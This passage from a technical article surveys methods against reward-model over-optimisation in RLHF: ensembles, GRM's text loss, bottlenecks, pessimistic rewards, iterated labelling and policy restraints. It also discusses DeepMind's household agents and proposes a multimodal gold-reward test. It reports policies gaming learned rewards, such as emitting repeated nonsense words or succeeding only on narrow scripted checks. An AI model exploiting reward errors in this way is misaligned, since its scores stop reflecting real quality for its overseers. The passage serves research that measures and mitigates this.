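GRM also did better than ensembles on the gold reward. In one PPO example, a user asked how to fly a kite, and the policy trained on the worst-case ensemble answered with a long string of repeated nonsense words. The policy trained on the ensemble mean gave a good answer.

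This comparison puts ensembles at a disadvantage, though, because Yang and colleagues used three members and no divergence penalty. Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable improvement from three members to four, and they recommended combining an ensemble with a small penalty. A fairer test would use each method at its best and account for the computation it needs. An ensemble of five takes about five times the computation of a single model for training and for every score, whereas a text head adds a little to training and nothing to scoring. A developer could also give every member of an ensemble an auxiliary loss, but neither study tried it.

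An information bottleneck limits how much information about the input the encoder's vectors can carry, so that the reward head receives little besides what predicts preferences. InfoRM, a 2024 method by Miao and colleagues, applies this idea to reward models. A bottleneck does almost the opposite of a text loss, which makes the encoder retain enough detail to write the answer. For images, a bottleneck might discard the shade of one patch of pixels, but also a spatial relation that rarely affects the labels. Yang and colleagues did not compare their method with a bottleneck, so their results don't show which approach is better.

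Other methods make the reward model more conservative. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a trained reward model to keep it from overestimating unfamiliar answers. A divergence penalty greatly improved policies trained on an ordinary reward but worsened those trained on the pessimistic one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also reports less over-optimisation with a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty.

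Collecting new labels on the policy's latest behaviour addresses the cause more directly, because the labels cover the situations the policy has moved into. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the cycle of labelling and training four times, with a gold reward in place of human labellers. In each round, they sampled two answers to each of 1,000 prompts from the current policy, labelled the pairs with the gold reward, and used a new reward model to train a new policy.

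After one round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, and clearly better than using only the newest labels. Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was most reliable, because policies that had already over-optimised often failed to recover. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

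Wolf and colleagues did not test an auxiliary loss. One would probably help most in the first round, when labels are fewest and the policy is about to start producing behaviour they don't cover. Whether the benefit would last until the fourth round is unknown.

### Restraining the policy

All of these methods except the divergence penalty change the reward. A developer can instead leave the reward unchanged and limit how much the policy changes, for example by continuing to train the policy to imitate people. This is easy to confuse with giving the reward model a policy head, because both add an imitation loss.

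*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) explains why imitation protects a policy. It trains the policy $\pi$ against the most unfavourable reward function that still fits the comparisons:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + L_R(r) \Big\}$$

Here $y$ is the policy's answer, $y_0$ is an answer from a baseline policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, and $\eta$ and $\beta$ are weights. Suppose two reward functions fit the comparisons equally well. One rates an unusual answer 3 points above the baseline's answer, and the other rates it 1 point below. Ordinary training might use the first, which would push the policy towards the unusual answer. This objective uses the second, so the policy scores better by staying with the baseline. If the baseline answers are the preferred ones in the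 data, solving the problem leads to a preference loss plus an imitation loss on those answers.

GRM's text loss comes from a related argument with the roles reversed. Yang and colleagues start with a reward model that trains against the policy that would exploit it most:

$$\min_\theta \Big\{ L_R(\theta) + \gamma \max_\pi J(\theta, \pi) \Big\}$$

where $J$ is the policy's expected reward minus a divergence penalty, and $\gamma$ is a weight. The best policy for a given reward has a known formula. Substituting it, along with some further assumptions, turns the objective into the reward loss plus a DPO loss and an imitation loss on that policy. Yang and colleagues then replaced this policy with a separate word-prediction head. That makes training practical but breaks the exact link between the head and the reward, so the derivation is a motivation for GRM and not a guarantee.

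An imitation loss on the reward model can change the score of an unusual answer but leaves the policy free to produce it, while an imitation loss on the policy makes the answer less likely without changing its score. A loss on the policy can also hide a bad reward. In the invented best-of-n case, the gold reward rises until $d = 2.5$ even for the weaker reward model. If something kept the policy at $d = 2$, both reward models would look safe, with gold rewards of 1.2 and 1.4.

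Researchers disagree about how much restraints on the policy achieve. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a divergence penalty achieved no more than stopping training early, although they warned that this could depend on their settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares several restraints. With the most accurate reward model, where over-optimisation was less of a problem, periodically resetting the reference policy did slightly better than the paper's own method, gradient regularisation. The best restraint may therefore depend on the reward model.

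To measure how an auxiliary loss affects the reward model, a developer should train one reward model with the loss and one without it, then train policies on each, both with and without an imitation loss. The policies trained without imitation show how robust the reward is, and those trained with imitation show whether any improvement still matters in the system the developer plans to use.

### What happened with DeepMind's household agents

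The largest experiment with an instruction-following agent tested only one of those four combinations. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trained a policy on the reward model described earlier, which was trained with both a cloning loss and a matching loss. The policy started from an agent that imitated people, and kept imitating recordings of people throughout reinforcement learning.

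Training the agent with live people would have been too slow, so the team recreated the starting state of a recorded episode and replayed the person's instructions while the agent acted freely. The replayed instructions didn't change in response to what the agent did, so the agent could not learn to ask a question and use the answer.

The average learned reward per episode rose steadily, by similar amounts on training and held-out episodes. This shows that the agent had not simply memorised its training episodes. The result doesn't rule out over-optimisation, because the same reward model scored both sets. If the model scored some odd behaviour too highly and the agent learned it, the learned reward would rise on held-out episodes as well.

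The independent measures are more convincing. People gave the final agent instructions in five-minute sessions and judged 89% of the interactions successful, which is about 93% of the rate for humans in the same role. This was significantly better than the agent trained by imitation alone, and the final agent also finished tasks sooner. On scripted tests of placing one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as the imitation agent, which had stopped improving. It also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters.

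So optimising this reward did improve true quality. But this experiment, too, has no ablation of the auxiliary losses, and the imitation loss kept the policy near human behaviour. It is therefore hard to tell whether the auxiliary losses made the reward robust or the policy never moved far enough to exploit the reward's mistakes.

The team also tried relabelling on one task, building towers. People asked the imitation agent to build towers of various objects in various places, which produced 55,000 episodes. Annotators marked these episodes, and the team trained a reward model on them and then trained a new agent. That agent took part in another 66,000 episodes, and the team trained a second reward model on both sets. Each round improved the agent, and after the second round it scored better than humans on the team's tower-building tests.

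This procedure pooled the labels from both rounds and started each new agent from the imitation agent's weights. It resembles the procedure that later worked best for Wolf and colleagues with text. Two rounds on one task can't show when the gains would stop.

### The missing multimodal test

No published gold-reward test appears to compare a multimodal reward model trained with an auxiliary loss to the same model trained without one as optimisation increases. Some experiments described earlier come close. Metcalf and colleagues trained policies on image-based rewards learned with and without next-state prediction and measured the true reward, but their reward model received no instructions. *Joint Reward Modeling* trained an image editor on rewards learned with and without a critique loss, but reported only the quality the editor reached, without a curve that could show a decline.

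*RoVRM* (2024) changes the training data instead, adding text comparisons to the training of a visual reward model, then uses the model for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. *BaseReward* tests two simple regularisers, one that pulls rewards towards zero and one that corrects for answer length. It evaluates them by the reward model's accuracy on comparisons and uses neither by default.

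*GRPO-Guard* (2025) tracks a gold score, averaged from three existing models of image quality, while image generators optimise another reward. The method changes how the generator updates, not the reward, but the same measurement could be used to compare reward models. *CriticHack* (2026) evaluates visual rewards while robot policies are optimised against them, so it is a natural starting point for similar tests in robotics.

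A developer could run this test in a simulated house, using a program that checks whether the duck is on the bed as the gold reward. The program labels pairs of attempts. The developer trains several reward models with a matching loss and several without, all on the same pairs, and freezes them. Each reward model first selects the best of 4, 16, 64 and 256 recorded attempts at each instruction, which takes little work because the attempts can be reused. The developer then uses each reward model to train policies with and without an imitation loss. The program measures success throughout.

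The program would also have to check more than the duck's final position, since a policy might knock over everything on the way to the bed. The 2022 team saw the effect of such narrow checks when it trained agents directly on the success signals from its six scripted tasks. The agents did well on those tasks but struggled when real people gave the instructions.
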